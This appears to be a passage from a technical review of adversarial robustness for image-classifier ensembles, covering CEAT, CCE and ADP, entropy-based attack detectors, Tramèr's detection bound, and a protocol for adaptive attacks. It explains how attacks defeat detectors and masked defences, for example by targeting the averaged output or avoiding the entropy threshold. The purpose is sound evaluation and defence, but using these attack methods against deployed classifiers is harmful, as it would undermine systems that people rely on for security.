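| Full CEAT | 85.74 | 59.25 |

The plain baseline already beats all six rivals under PGD, with a 4.9-point lead over FASTEN. CEAT's additions together gain another 2.9 points, but its new idea, weighting by disagreement, accounts for only 0.7 to 0.8 points. That is not much more than the sampling error on 10,000 test images, and Li and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs.

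The ablation doesn't include AutoAttack, so the baseline may account for an even larger share of the lead under that attack. When Li and colleagues raised μ, accuracy rose under PGD but fell slightly under AutoAttack, so the added terms seem to help mainly against PGD, the weaker attack.

Adding CEAT's two weighted terms to each of the older methods raised AutoAttack accuracy every time, by between 0.9 points for FASTEN and 9.5 for GAL, but the best combination reached only 48.6%. Adding the same terms to the plain baseline gave 51.8%, so in these experiments CEAT's terms worked better without any of the older methods. Sharing one optimiser between members may also have lowered the accuracy of ADP, GAL and TRS.

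Mixing architectures or adding a fourth member made little difference to CEAT. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.8% with a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32, and 53.2% with four ResNet-20s. The competing methods' results in this test need checking, because the published figures for GAL are identical in both settings, as are those for TRS.

### Examples made against one member or against the ensemble

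The choice of which adversarial examples to train members on comes up again with CEAT's baseline. Attacking the ensemble's average and attacking each member separately take about the same compute per step, because both run each of the N members once. Separate attacks are easier to run on different machines.

The two kinds of example put pressure on different members. Let p_i be the probability that member i gives to the true class, and ℓ_i = −ln p_i its loss. The gradient of the ensemble's loss is

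$$\nabla_x\Big(-\ln\frac1N\sum_i p_i\Big)=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x\ell_i .$$

If three members give the true class 60%, 30% and 10%, the attack weights their gradients by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Most of the weight goes to the member that is still right, and little goes to the one already fooled. This suits an attacker who wants to defeat the average, but the third member then trains on an example far from its worst case. It may stay weak under direct attack, as the members of the jointly trained and ADP ensembles did in Bui and colleagues' tests.

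The same weights apply in training when the loss uses the average. The third member's parameters then receive only a tenth of the update that its own loss would give, although it is the member that most needs correcting. With separate losses it receives the full update, which is a good reason to keep them even when the examples are made against the ensemble, as Li and colleagues' baseline does.

Yang and colleagues found that plain adversarial training worked best with examples made against the ensemble, while combining it with DVERGE worked best with examples made against each member. They don't explain the difference or give figures for the alternatives. One possible reason is that DVERGE already trains each member on changes computed from the others, so the examples it lacks are those made against itself.

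Results differ more between research groups than between most methods. Yang and colleagues' plain adversarial training of three ResNet-20s gave 77.2% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD at a budget of 0.03. Li and colleagues' baseline, which also trained three ResNet-20s on adversarial examples made against the ensemble, gave 85.5% and 56.4%. Li and colleagues used a somewhat weaker PGD, but that cannot explain the 8-point difference in clean accuracy. The optimiser, the learning rate and other training details must matter a great deal.

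A method's published lead of 3 or 4 points over someone else's is therefore weak evidence for the idea behind it. Before adding any of these penalties, it makes sense to train two plain ensembles with the same settings. The first is the baseline of separately trained members recommended earlier. The second keeps a separate loss for each member but trains on examples made against the average. A penalty then has to beat whichever of the two does better under AutoAttack.

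## Detecting attacks from the members' uncertainty

If an attack leaves an ensemble's members uncertain, the ensemble can flag the input and pass it to a person or another system instead of answering. Bui and colleagues train for this with a second setting of CCE, which they call the detection mode. It makes the ensemble more accurate on clean images and separates those images well from examples made with PGD and two similar attacks. However, the ensemble loses almost all of its accuracy under stronger attacks.

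### Training members to be uncertain under attack

The detection mode differs from the robustness mode only in the two weights on the crossing terms of the CCE loss. The promoting weight is 0 instead of 1, and the demoting weight is 5 instead of 1. Members therefore learn only to be uncertain about one another's adversarial examples, not to classify them.

The trained members are confident on clean images and close to uniform on adversarial ones. It is not obvious why they should be uncertain about their own adversarial examples, which they train to classify. Part of the reason may be the conflict that arises when attacks on different members end at the same point. For a member that gives the true class probability p and spreads the rest evenly, the earlier formula for the push on that class's logit becomes

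$$(1-p)\Big[\,1-5\,p\,(1-p)\ln\frac{9p}{1-p}\,\Big].$$

This is positive while p is below about 25%, negative between 25% and 96%, and positive again above 96%. A member that starts below 96% therefore settles near 25%, with about 8% on each of the other classes. No term makes the members uncertain about clean images, so they can stay confident on them.

Such a flat output is easy to flag, but the true class leads by only 16 percentage points, so a small further perturbation of the image can change the prediction.

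### Entropy, the threshold and the ROC curve

The detector flags an input if the entropy (−Σ p ln p) of the ensemble's averaged output exceeds a threshold. With ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of two members' averaged output depends on both how uncertain each member is and how much they disagree. In the table, a member that gives one class 98% spreads the other 2% evenly over the remaining nine classes.

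| Members' outputs on one image | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|
| Both give the same class 98% | 0.14 |
| Each gives a different class 98% | 0.81 |
| One gives a class 98%, the other is uniform | 1.70 |
| Both are uniform | 2.30 |

One uncertain member raises the entropy more than two confident members that contradict each other, which is a reason to train for uncertainty as well as disagreement. If an attack makes both members 98% confident in the same wrong class, the entropy is 0.14. A clean image that both members classify correctly with the same confidence also has an entropy of 0.14, so no entropy threshold can separate the two images.

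Raising the entropy threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose five clean images have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and five attacked images have 0.7, 1.4, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2.

| Threshold | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 60% | 0% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the attacked image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88, or 88 on a 100-point scale. Random guessing gives 50.

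### Detection results for CCE and ADP

Bui and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two members. They used 20 steps each of PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which also uses the direction of earlier steps. At a budget of 8/255, they report accurate and consistent detection of all three attacks. When they varied the PGD budget from 1/255 to 24/255, the AUC was still 93.4 out of 100 at 1/255, where they expected detection to be hardest because the attacked images look almost identical to the originals. The captions of both ROC plots name the robustness mode, but the text describes the detection mode, so the captions are probably wrong.

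Readers should be cautious about the finding that detection gets easier as the budget grows. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so an attacker with a larger budget can always use an example that escaped detection at a smaller budget. Against the best possible attack, then, detection cannot get easier as the budget grows. It did here because PGD used the larger budget to raise the classification loss further, which happened to make the examples easier to flag.

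Bui and colleagues also give no AUC for an ensemble trained without demoting, so it is unknown how much the demoting contributes to detection. They say they aim only to show that CCE is flexible, not to compete with other detectors.

Pang and colleagues had tried detection with ADP in 2019. They scored each image with D, the diversity measure from ADP's training loss. Unlike entropy, D ignores how much probability the members give to the wrong classes. They tested the score on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images and concluded that it detects attacks effectively. The attack budgets were much larger than in their classification tests, so the attacks almost always succeeded. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks as small as 1/255. They also share the weakness of the CCE tests, because the attacks aimed only to change the predicted class.

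### Higher clean accuracy and the loss of robustness

The detection mode raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both architectures. The table gives percentages.

| Ensemble | Joint training | ADP | CCE, robustness mode | CCE, detection mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, 2 members | 76.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| Small CNN, 3 members | 76.7 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-20, 2 members | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 91.0 |
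| ResNet-20, 3 members | 86.1 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 91.6 |

Bui and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity among the members. A simpler explanation is that strong demoting undoes most of the adversarial training, and with it the usual loss of clean accuracy. Three ResNet-20 members that Pang and colleagues trained without any defence reached 93.2% clean accuracy, and Bui and colleagues took their ResNet training settings from that work. The detection mode thus recovers about four fifths of the clean accuracy that CCE's robustness mode loses relative to ordinary training.

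Results for the two-member CNN ensemble support this explanation. Promoting is off in every column, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

| | Demoting weight 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 76.6 | 83.2 | 86.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 43.4 | 43.3 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| SPSA | 44.3 | 44.4 | 30.4 | 5.3 |
| AutoAttack | 29.2 | 29.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Clean accuracy rises most between weights 1 and 2, the same range in which accuracy under AutoAttack collapses. At weight 5, AutoAttack failed on only about two of the 1,000 test images.

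The ensemble at weight 5 also shows clear signs of gradient masking, since its accuracy is 5.3% under SPSA, which only estimates gradients, and 26.1% under PGD, which computes them. Bui and colleagues tested the detector with PGD and its close relatives, which miss many of this ensemble's adversarial examples.

The AutoAttack result does not show that the detector fails, because Bui and colleagues scored AutoAttack and SPSA only by whether the ensemble's top class was right and did not check whether the detector would have flagged the examples. If AutoAttack mostly pushed a flat output slightly towards a wrong class, the entropy would remain high and the detector would catch most of the examples, but it would miss any where both members are confidently wrong. The share of images that end up both wrong and unflagged under AutoAttack could therefore lie anywhere between 0% and 99.8%.

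### Attackers who know about the detector

An attack defeats a detecting ensemble by finding any point in the ball where the ensemble's prediction is wrong and its entropy is below the threshold. Ordinary PGD doesn't optimize for low entropy, so even if the ensemble flags the one image PGD returns, other points in the ball may still defeat it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, a limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but not its parameters, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters. Bui and colleagues gave their attacks the ensemble's weights and averaging rule but describe no attack that accounted for the entropy threshold, so their tests of the detector cover only a zero-knowledge attacker.

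Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each one. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detector closest to an ensemble ran a single network 30 times with random units switched off and flagged inputs on which the outputs varied too much. It detected 95% of the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from a strong attack when the attacker was unaware of the detector. A first attempt to evade it left 60% of the examples detected. An evaluator who stopped there might have judged the detector secure, but Carlini and Wagner went on to defeat it.

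Combining detectors does not solve the problem either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied feature squeezing, which runs one network on an image and two simplified copies of it, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. This also detects attacks by disagreement, but between versions of one image instead of between members of an ensemble. An attacker who knew of the defence could make examples on which the outputs agreed. The researchers also combined three detectors that others had developed independently. Evading all three took hardly more distortion than evading the strongest one. They suggest transfer may be the reason, since examples that evade one detector often evade others.

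The record of similar detectors makes the AUC reported for CCE's detector weak evidence of security. Nobody in these studies attacked the detector, so they don't prove that it would fail.

### A detector trained on an "adversarial" class

Another approach is to train an ensemble to recognise adversarial examples as a separate class. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) applies this to network intrusion detection, where a model classifies records of network traffic as normal or malicious. An attacker alters the features of a malicious record so that the model classifies it as normal. Alatawi used 6.3 million records and eight attack methods, ran all the attacks against one neural network, and then transferred them to other models.

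The resulting defence is an ensemble of decision-tree models that classify records as normal, attack or adversarial. The attack success rate, the share of altered records that pass as normal, averaged 56% for undefended models (the abstract gives 41%), 25% for individual models trained with the adversarial class, and 3% for the ensemble. Ensembles without adversarial training did no better than single models, at 52% to 60%.

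The drop from 25% to 3% overstates the ensemble's contribution, because the 25% is an average over many kinds of model, while the ensemble uses only the best of them, LightGBM. Alatawi's summary index, which averages two measures of accuracy with the share of attacks that fail, is 0.95 for a single adversarially trained LightGBM model and 0.98 for the ensemble.

The tests are also narrow, because they used the same eight attack methods that the ensemble was trained on. A second classifier identified the method behind an altered record with 97% accuracy, so each method leaves a recognisable trace. The detector may have learned those traces instead of something that all adversarial examples share. Even so, 27% of the examples from one method, ZOO, passed as normal. Alatawi altered numerical features rather than actual network packets, and limits the conclusions to transferred attacks of the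 kinds tested.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested a detector of this kind, a single network with an added adversarial class. On MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than those needed against an undefended network. When the attacker knew only the training method and trained a copy on different data, 98% of the examples still transferred. Alatawi's ensemble is a different kind of model and might be more robust, but a low success rate for transferred attacks is not evidence that it is.

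### What near-perfect detection would imply

Detection looks easier than classification, because the ensemble only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is limited. From any detector that is robust at a budget ε, one can build a classifier that is equally robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a class, return that class.
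2. If it flags the input, search all points within ε/2 of the input for one that it does not flag, and return the class it gives there.

Suppose the input lies within ε/2 of a clean image on which the detector is robust. Every point in the search is then within ε of the clean image, so the detector either classifies it correctly or flags it. The search covers the clean image, which the detector does not flag, so the search always finds an unflagged point and returns the correct label.

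Nobody can carry out this search exhaustively for a large neural network, so the construction is not a practical defence. It is useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. From a detector's published rates, Tramèr derives the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\;\ge\;1-(\text{false-alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{clean error}),$$

and compares it with the best classifier at half the budget. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One of them claimed at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget.

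Applying the same check to CCE requires assuming detection and false-alarm rates, because an AUC alone gives no useful bound. Suppose that the two-member ResNet ensemble, with its clean error of 9.0%, caught 95% of all possible attacks at 8/255 and raised false alarms on 5% of clean images. This would imply that a classifier exists with at least 81% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, a single network trained without extra data, had about 79%. Two small networks are unlikely to have matched that by adding an entropy threshold.

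Tramèr acknowledges a gap in the argument. The implied classifier needs an enormous amount of computation, and such classifiers might be much more robust than practical ones. But evidence so far suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computation does, so he thinks a detector that far exceeds the bound is more likely to be broken than to be a breakthrough.

Detection can still be worthwhile. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, the best classifier on CIFAR-10 was provably right on 39% of images for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a practical detector reached 37% at 8/255. A builder who lets the ensemble flag inputs can therefore hope to defend against perturbations about twice as large, but should be suspicious of a much larger gain.

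### Measures to report

An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Two detectors with CCE's AUC of 93.4 can differ greatly at a low false-alarm rate. In one case, 13.2% of attacked images score just like clean ones and the rest score higher than every clean image. In another, 13.2% of clean images score just like attacked ones and the rest score lower than every attacked image.

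| | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Some attacked images look clean | 87% | 87% |
| Some clean images look attacked | 38% | 8% |

Low false-alarm rates matter because most inputs are usually clean. If one input in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of clean inputs, about 98% of the inputs it flags will be clean. The builder should choose the acceptable false-alarm rate first, set the threshold on held-out clean images, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

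Even this rate leaves out whether the ensemble's answer was right. An unflagged attack does no harm if the prediction is still correct. Tramèr's robust risk with detection covers both questions. Let g(x) be the class that the ensemble gives, or "flag". The risk is the share of images for which

$$g(x)\neq y\quad\text{or}\quad g(x')\notin\{y,\text{flag}\}\ \text{ for some } x'\in\mathcal B(x,\epsilon).$$

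Requiring the clean image to be both correctly classified and unflagged prevents a detector from scoring well by flagging everything. In an invented example, an ensemble classifies 860 of 1,000 clean images correctly. It flags 50 of the 1,000, including 30 that it classified correctly, which leaves 830 images both correct and unflagged. If an attacker who knows the threshold can find a misclassified, unflagged adversarial example for 240 of these, the robust accuracy with detection is 59% (590 of 1,000). Unlike an AUC, this figure can be compared directly with the robust accuracy of an ensemble that has no detector.

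CCE's entropy detector can be tested without a new attack by running it on the AutoAttack examples for the detection mode and measuring the share that are both misclassified and unflagged. A high share would be enough to reject the detector, while a low one would justify the more laborious test with an attacker who knows the threshold. Running the same test on separately trained members without demoting would show whether the detection mode is worth its loss of robustness. Until someone has run these tests, the robustness mode or plain separate training is the safer choice for an ensemble that has to withstand attack.

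## Testing the whole ensemble with attacks designed for it

The robust accuracies published for ensembles have often been far too high. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Most of the original papers already included adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The new attacks used well-known tools and were usually simpler than the old ones.

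### What low transfer leaves open

A transfer test tries only a few points in each ball, while an attack on the whole ensemble can choose any point. Suppose the ensemble averages the scores of two linear members with weights w₁ and w₂. A direct attack lowers member 1's score by ε‖w₁‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights. The best attack on the ensemble lowers the average score by

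$$\epsilon\,\Big\|\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\Big\|_1 .$$

If an attack on member 1 has no effect on member 2, it lowers the average by half of the damage it does to member 1. An attack on the whole ensemble does at least that much damage to the average and at most twice as much. In the earlier linear examples, the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) give the minimum, and (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) give the maximum. Transfer is zero for both pairs, so measuring it cannot distinguish them. With N members and no transfer between them, the minimum falls to 1/N of the damage a direct attack does to one member, while the maximum is still the full amount.

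Low transfer therefore makes a robust ensemble possible without guaranteeing one, as DVERGE's collapse under an attack on its averaged output showed.

### Too few steps

An attack that stops early can make even an undefended ensemble look robust. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked a pair of ordinary networks and a pair they adversarially trained together. They also tried adversarial examples made on two outside networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

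| | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Examples from outside networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 38 | 2 | 22 |
| Adversarially trained pair | 52 | 52 | 85 |

After 20 attack steps, the ordinary pair seemed to have most of the trained pair's robustness. The outside examples had already shown that something was wrong, because they lowered accuracy more than an attack that used the pair's own weights. The direct check is to keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

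The same weakness explains much of ADP's apparent robustness. Its original evaluation used a ten-step attack, with each step a tenth of the perturbation budget, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tested the released ensemble of ResNet-20s, making successive changes to the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
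| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| B&B attack added | 5% |
| B&B repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The original results contained two clues that the attacks had stopped too early. At a budget of 0.02, ADP seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%), which would be surprising for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. The basic iterative method also tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. Testing with many attacks did not help, because most were similar to PGD and stopped just as early.

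Bui and colleagues objected that the attack began from examples made with a larger budget than the one used in training. The B&B attack did start from examples made at a budget of 0.15, but it then moves back towards the original image, and an example counts only if it ends within 0.01. PGD, which never leaves the 0.01 ball, had already reduced accuracy to 7%, so the objection does little to support ADP's claim. More importantly, Bui and colleagues combined ADP with adversarial training in their own comparison, so the original version's failure is weak evidence about the version they tested.

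### Attacking the wrong output

An ensemble attack can also fail because it optimises something other than the ensemble's decision. Pinot and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence with two networks, one adversarially trained and the other trained on the first one's adversarial examples. For each input, the system picks one of the two at random and returns its answer. Their attack averaged the two networks' logits, which the system never does.

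In their work on margin boosting, Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, which is much closer to a random choice between members. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.72% under the original attack and 37.37% under theirs. A single network of the same architecture with plain adversarial training had 45.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, so the second member seems to have made the system worse.

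A two-class example shows how logits can mislead an attacker. Suppose member 1 favours the true class by 8 logits and member 2 favours it by 2, and the attacker can reduce either margin by 3.

| Attack | Margins afterwards | Average logit margin | Average probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| On member 1 | 5 and 2 | 3.5 | 94% |
| On member 2 | 8 and −1 | 3.5 | 63% |

Only the second attack succeeds, but the average logit margin is the same for both. In the published results, adversarial examples made on the first network alone reduced the system's accuracy to 54.60%, lower than under the attack meant to target the whole system. An ensemble attack that reduces accuracy less than an attack on one member is badly designed or has not converged.

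Averaging the members' separate losses can cause a similar problem when the ensemble averages probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and two members. On one candidate example, the members give the true class probabilities of 99% and 2%. On another, both give it 45%. The first example has the higher average loss (1.96 against 0.80), but the ensemble still classifies it correctly, with a probability of 50.5%, and misclassifies the second. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, so the averaged loss is inconsistent.

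A consistent choice is the highest average probability of any wrong class minus the average probability of the true class, since this is positive exactly when the ensemble is wrong. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, used this probability margin on 29 leading robust models and report that it beat the other single attacks they tried. Writing p_y for the probability of the true class and p_max for that of the strongest wrong class, the gradient is

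$$\nabla_x(p_{\max}-p_y)=p_{\max}\,\nabla_x\ln p_{\max}-p_y\,\nabla_x\ln p_y .$$

The first term pushes the input towards one particular wrong class, and the second pushes it away from the true class, towards any other class. For an ensemble, both probabilities should be averaged over the members.

Inconsistent losses can still find adversarial examples. EMPIR, another ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, takes a majority vote of one ordinary network and two that store their weights and activations with very few bits. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three members' probabilities rather than on the vote. This left 1.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at the larger budget of 0.1. Grefenstette and colleagues tried several losses against their four-member ensemble. Attacking the mean of the members' losses worked slightly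 better than attacking a random member at each step and much better than attacking the member with the highest loss. It makes sense to search with several losses but to judge every example by the deployed ensemble's prediction.

### When one member supplies the gradient

Even an attack on the right output can focus on the wrong member. The gradient of an averaging ensemble gives more weight to members that still classify the input correctly, but it multiplies that weight by each member's own gradient, which almost vanishes when the member is very confident. With two classes, a member that assigns probability p_i to the true class contributes in proportion to p_i(1 − p_i), if the members' logits are equally sensitive to the input.

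If three members give the true class 99.99%, 99.99% and 30%, the third contributes about 2,100 times as much to the gradient as either of the others, so PGD mostly attacks that member. But lowering its probability to zero would leave the average at 67%, and the ensemble would still be right. Recording each member's probability for the true class at the start and end of the attack would reveal this problem, because the third member's would fall to nearly zero while the others' hardly changed.

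An attacker can fix this by using logits, whose gradients do not vanish with confidence, and by giving more weight during the search to the members that are still right. MORA, an attack that Gao, Xu and colleagues published in 2022 for evaluating ensembles, reweights the members. Using only the sign of each member's gradient, as Ravikumar and colleagues did, also stops one member from dominating, but members that are already wrong still influence the change to every pixel.

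*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) treats the members as separate targets and searches for examples that fool every member and the ensemble itself. It reports how often an example fools each member and how often it fools all of them at once. These figures help show where an attack is failing, but the ensemble's accuracy is still needed because an averaging ensemble can be wrong when some of its members are right.

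### Masked gradients

Sometimes no choice of weights helps, because the gradient of the combined output is useless. One ensemble in the 2020 study uses several networks to predict the digits of a binary code word for each class. The attack on it had to compute gradients through a sigmoid and two logarithms, which made the calculation numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and used a loss on the raw scores, which reduced accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Targeting each wrong class in turn, restarting five times and keeping any success along the way reduced it to below 5%, compared with the 57% reported in the original paper.

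Testing with a very large budget had revealed the masking. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, and a classifier can give that grey image only one answer. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so robust accuracy at this budget cannot exceed 10%, and an attack that leaves it higher is failing. The accuracy reported for the code-word ensemble fell as the budget grew, but it had not reached zero at 0.5.

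A more recent case shows that AutoAttack can fail in the same way. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense combines predictions from several layers of one network, rather than from separately trained members. The network's input is a set of noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest score for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the official code and attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

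| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version that averages the layers, transferred back | 32.6% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% |

Attacking the simpler version worked better because CrossMax itself masked the gradient. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%. With 100 images, the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small compared with the 51-point fall.

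Two existing tests had exposed the problem. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes. The second replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one only 60% of the time. This case also shows that perturbations of a fragile network can look like the target class to a person. The defence's supporters had pointed out that its perturbations had this property, which is common in robust networks.

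The evaluators first used an attack with several stages and mistakenly measured the budget afresh at each stage, so some perturbations were up to ten times too large. They now save the final images and use a separate script to check and score them.

### A test protocol

These failures suggest the following order of tests for an averaging or voting ensemble:

1. Attack each member directly, then run the saved examples through the whole ensemble as well as the other members. This gives a first upper limit on robust accuracy.
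2. Attack the exact output that the deployed ensemble uses, including any preprocessing. Start with 100 steps of PGD and several random starts, try at least two losses, and double the steps until accuracy stops falling. For a vote, search with averaged probabilities and score the vote.
3. Run AutoAttack on the same output.
4. Run attacks that need no gradient from the ensemble. If any of them fools images that survived the earlier steps, suspect gradient masking.
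5. Design an adaptive attack around whatever looked suspicious. Depending on the ensemble, this could mean reweighting members, replacing the combining rule or averaging over random noise. If the ensemble flags inputs, the attack must also avoid the flag.
6. Count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it. Save the examples and use separate code to check that each lies within the budget.

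For step 4, Square Attack and SPSA need only the ensemble's output scores. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes another option that works even when the system returns only a class. The attacker labels training images by querying the defence, trains a substitute network on them, and transfers adversarial examples made on the substitute. The paper tests nine defences, including ADP and the code-word ensemble, with attacks of this kind and others that don't use the defence's weights. Seven of the defences improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

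AutoAttack remains a good standard test for ordinary robust networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compared it with larger sets of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. They scored each attack by how much robust accuracy it removed across all budgets, relative to the best result from all the attacks in their pool. On 13 networks not used to design the attack sets, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% under the ℓ∞ distance. Their largest set, which allows 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, matched AutoAttack or beat it slightly on ten of the 13.

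An ensemble that averages the probabilities of adversarially trained networks is much more like its members than like CrossMax, so AutoAttack is unlikely to be wrong by 50 points. AutoAttack's results deserve far more suspicion when an ensemble uses a novel combining rule or randomness. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary in its documentation (the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms). It invites outside evaluations, particularly when AutoAttack outputs a warning that its result may be too high.

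Scionis and colleagues also argue against testing at a single budget. When they varied the budget, each of ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the AutoAttack ranking. Ensemble members with different training may well change rank too, so an ensemble's accuracy is worth reporting at every budget. Attacks that find the smallest successful change to an input can measure this in one run.

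### Enough images and enough training runs

The number of test images should depend on the difference someone wants to claim. When two ensembles face attacks on the same images, the information lies in the images on which exactly one of them survives. If these make up a share d of the test set, detecting a true difference of δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes roughly

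$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}$$

images. With d at 10%, a difference of 2 points needs about 2,000 images. A thousand images, the number Bui and colleagues used for AutoAttack, can reliably show a difference of about 2.8 points, and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one of about 0.9. The formula requires the results for each image, which papers rarely publish.

Testing on more images does not reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs and each method is trained three times, the two methods' averages must differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Many of the gains reported for ensemble methods are smaller than that. A builder with limited time should first test models from several training runs with AutoAttack on one or two thousand images, and use the full test set for the final comparison.

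### Fair baselines

An ensemble of three members takes about three times the compute of one member, so beating a single member proves little. The comparison should include the two plain adversarially trained ensembles recommended earlier, with the same number of members, and one larger network that uses as much compute per prediction as the ensemble. All the models should be trained with the same attack and data and given the same amount of tuning.

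Zhang and colleagues made part of this comparison in their margin-boosting work. They trained five ResNet-18 members, with 55.9 million weights in total, and one ResNet-152 with 58.2 million. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

| Network or ensemble | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Five members trained jointly | 82.6 | 51.7 |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.7 | 52.3 |
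| Five trained in turn, ordinary loss | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Five trained in turn, modified loss | 86.2 | 54.4 |

The best ensemble beat the larger network by 2.1 points of robust accuracy and 3.5 points of clean accuracy. An older boosting method that uses the ordinary loss achieved roughly half of the robust gain. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the table has no separately trained members and Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on these ensembles. Models with equal numbers of weights may also need different amounts of compute, which a builder should measure directly.

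The jointly trained two-member ensemble in Grefenstette and colleagues' work also beat a wider network of about the same size, but going from two members to four only raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 52% to 53% at the end of training. When extra members help so little, the same compute may be better used to make each member larger.

The baseline should also use newer training methods. Zhang and colleagues raised the AutoAttack accuracy of one large network, a WideResNet-34-10, from 50.1% to 54.7% by combining their modified loss with AWP, a method that also perturbs the weights during training. That 4.6-point gain is as large as many of those reported for ensembles. If an ensemble uses such a method, the single network it is compared with must use it too.

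### Where small ensembles stand

The ensembles of small networks described earlier score well below the leading models on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best CCE ensemble reached 31.9% accuracy and CEAT's three ResNet-20s reached 51.8%, compared with 75.28% for the best model on RobustBench. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which is less complete, lists three single networks of a very wide architecture at 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1%.

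The leading networks are much larger, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether ensembles are a good idea, but it does matter for choosing a system. If compute is plentiful, one of the strongest single networks is a far better starting point than three small members, and a builder could then test whether adding a second strong network helps. If compute is tight, an ensemble needs to beat the best single network that fits the same limit.
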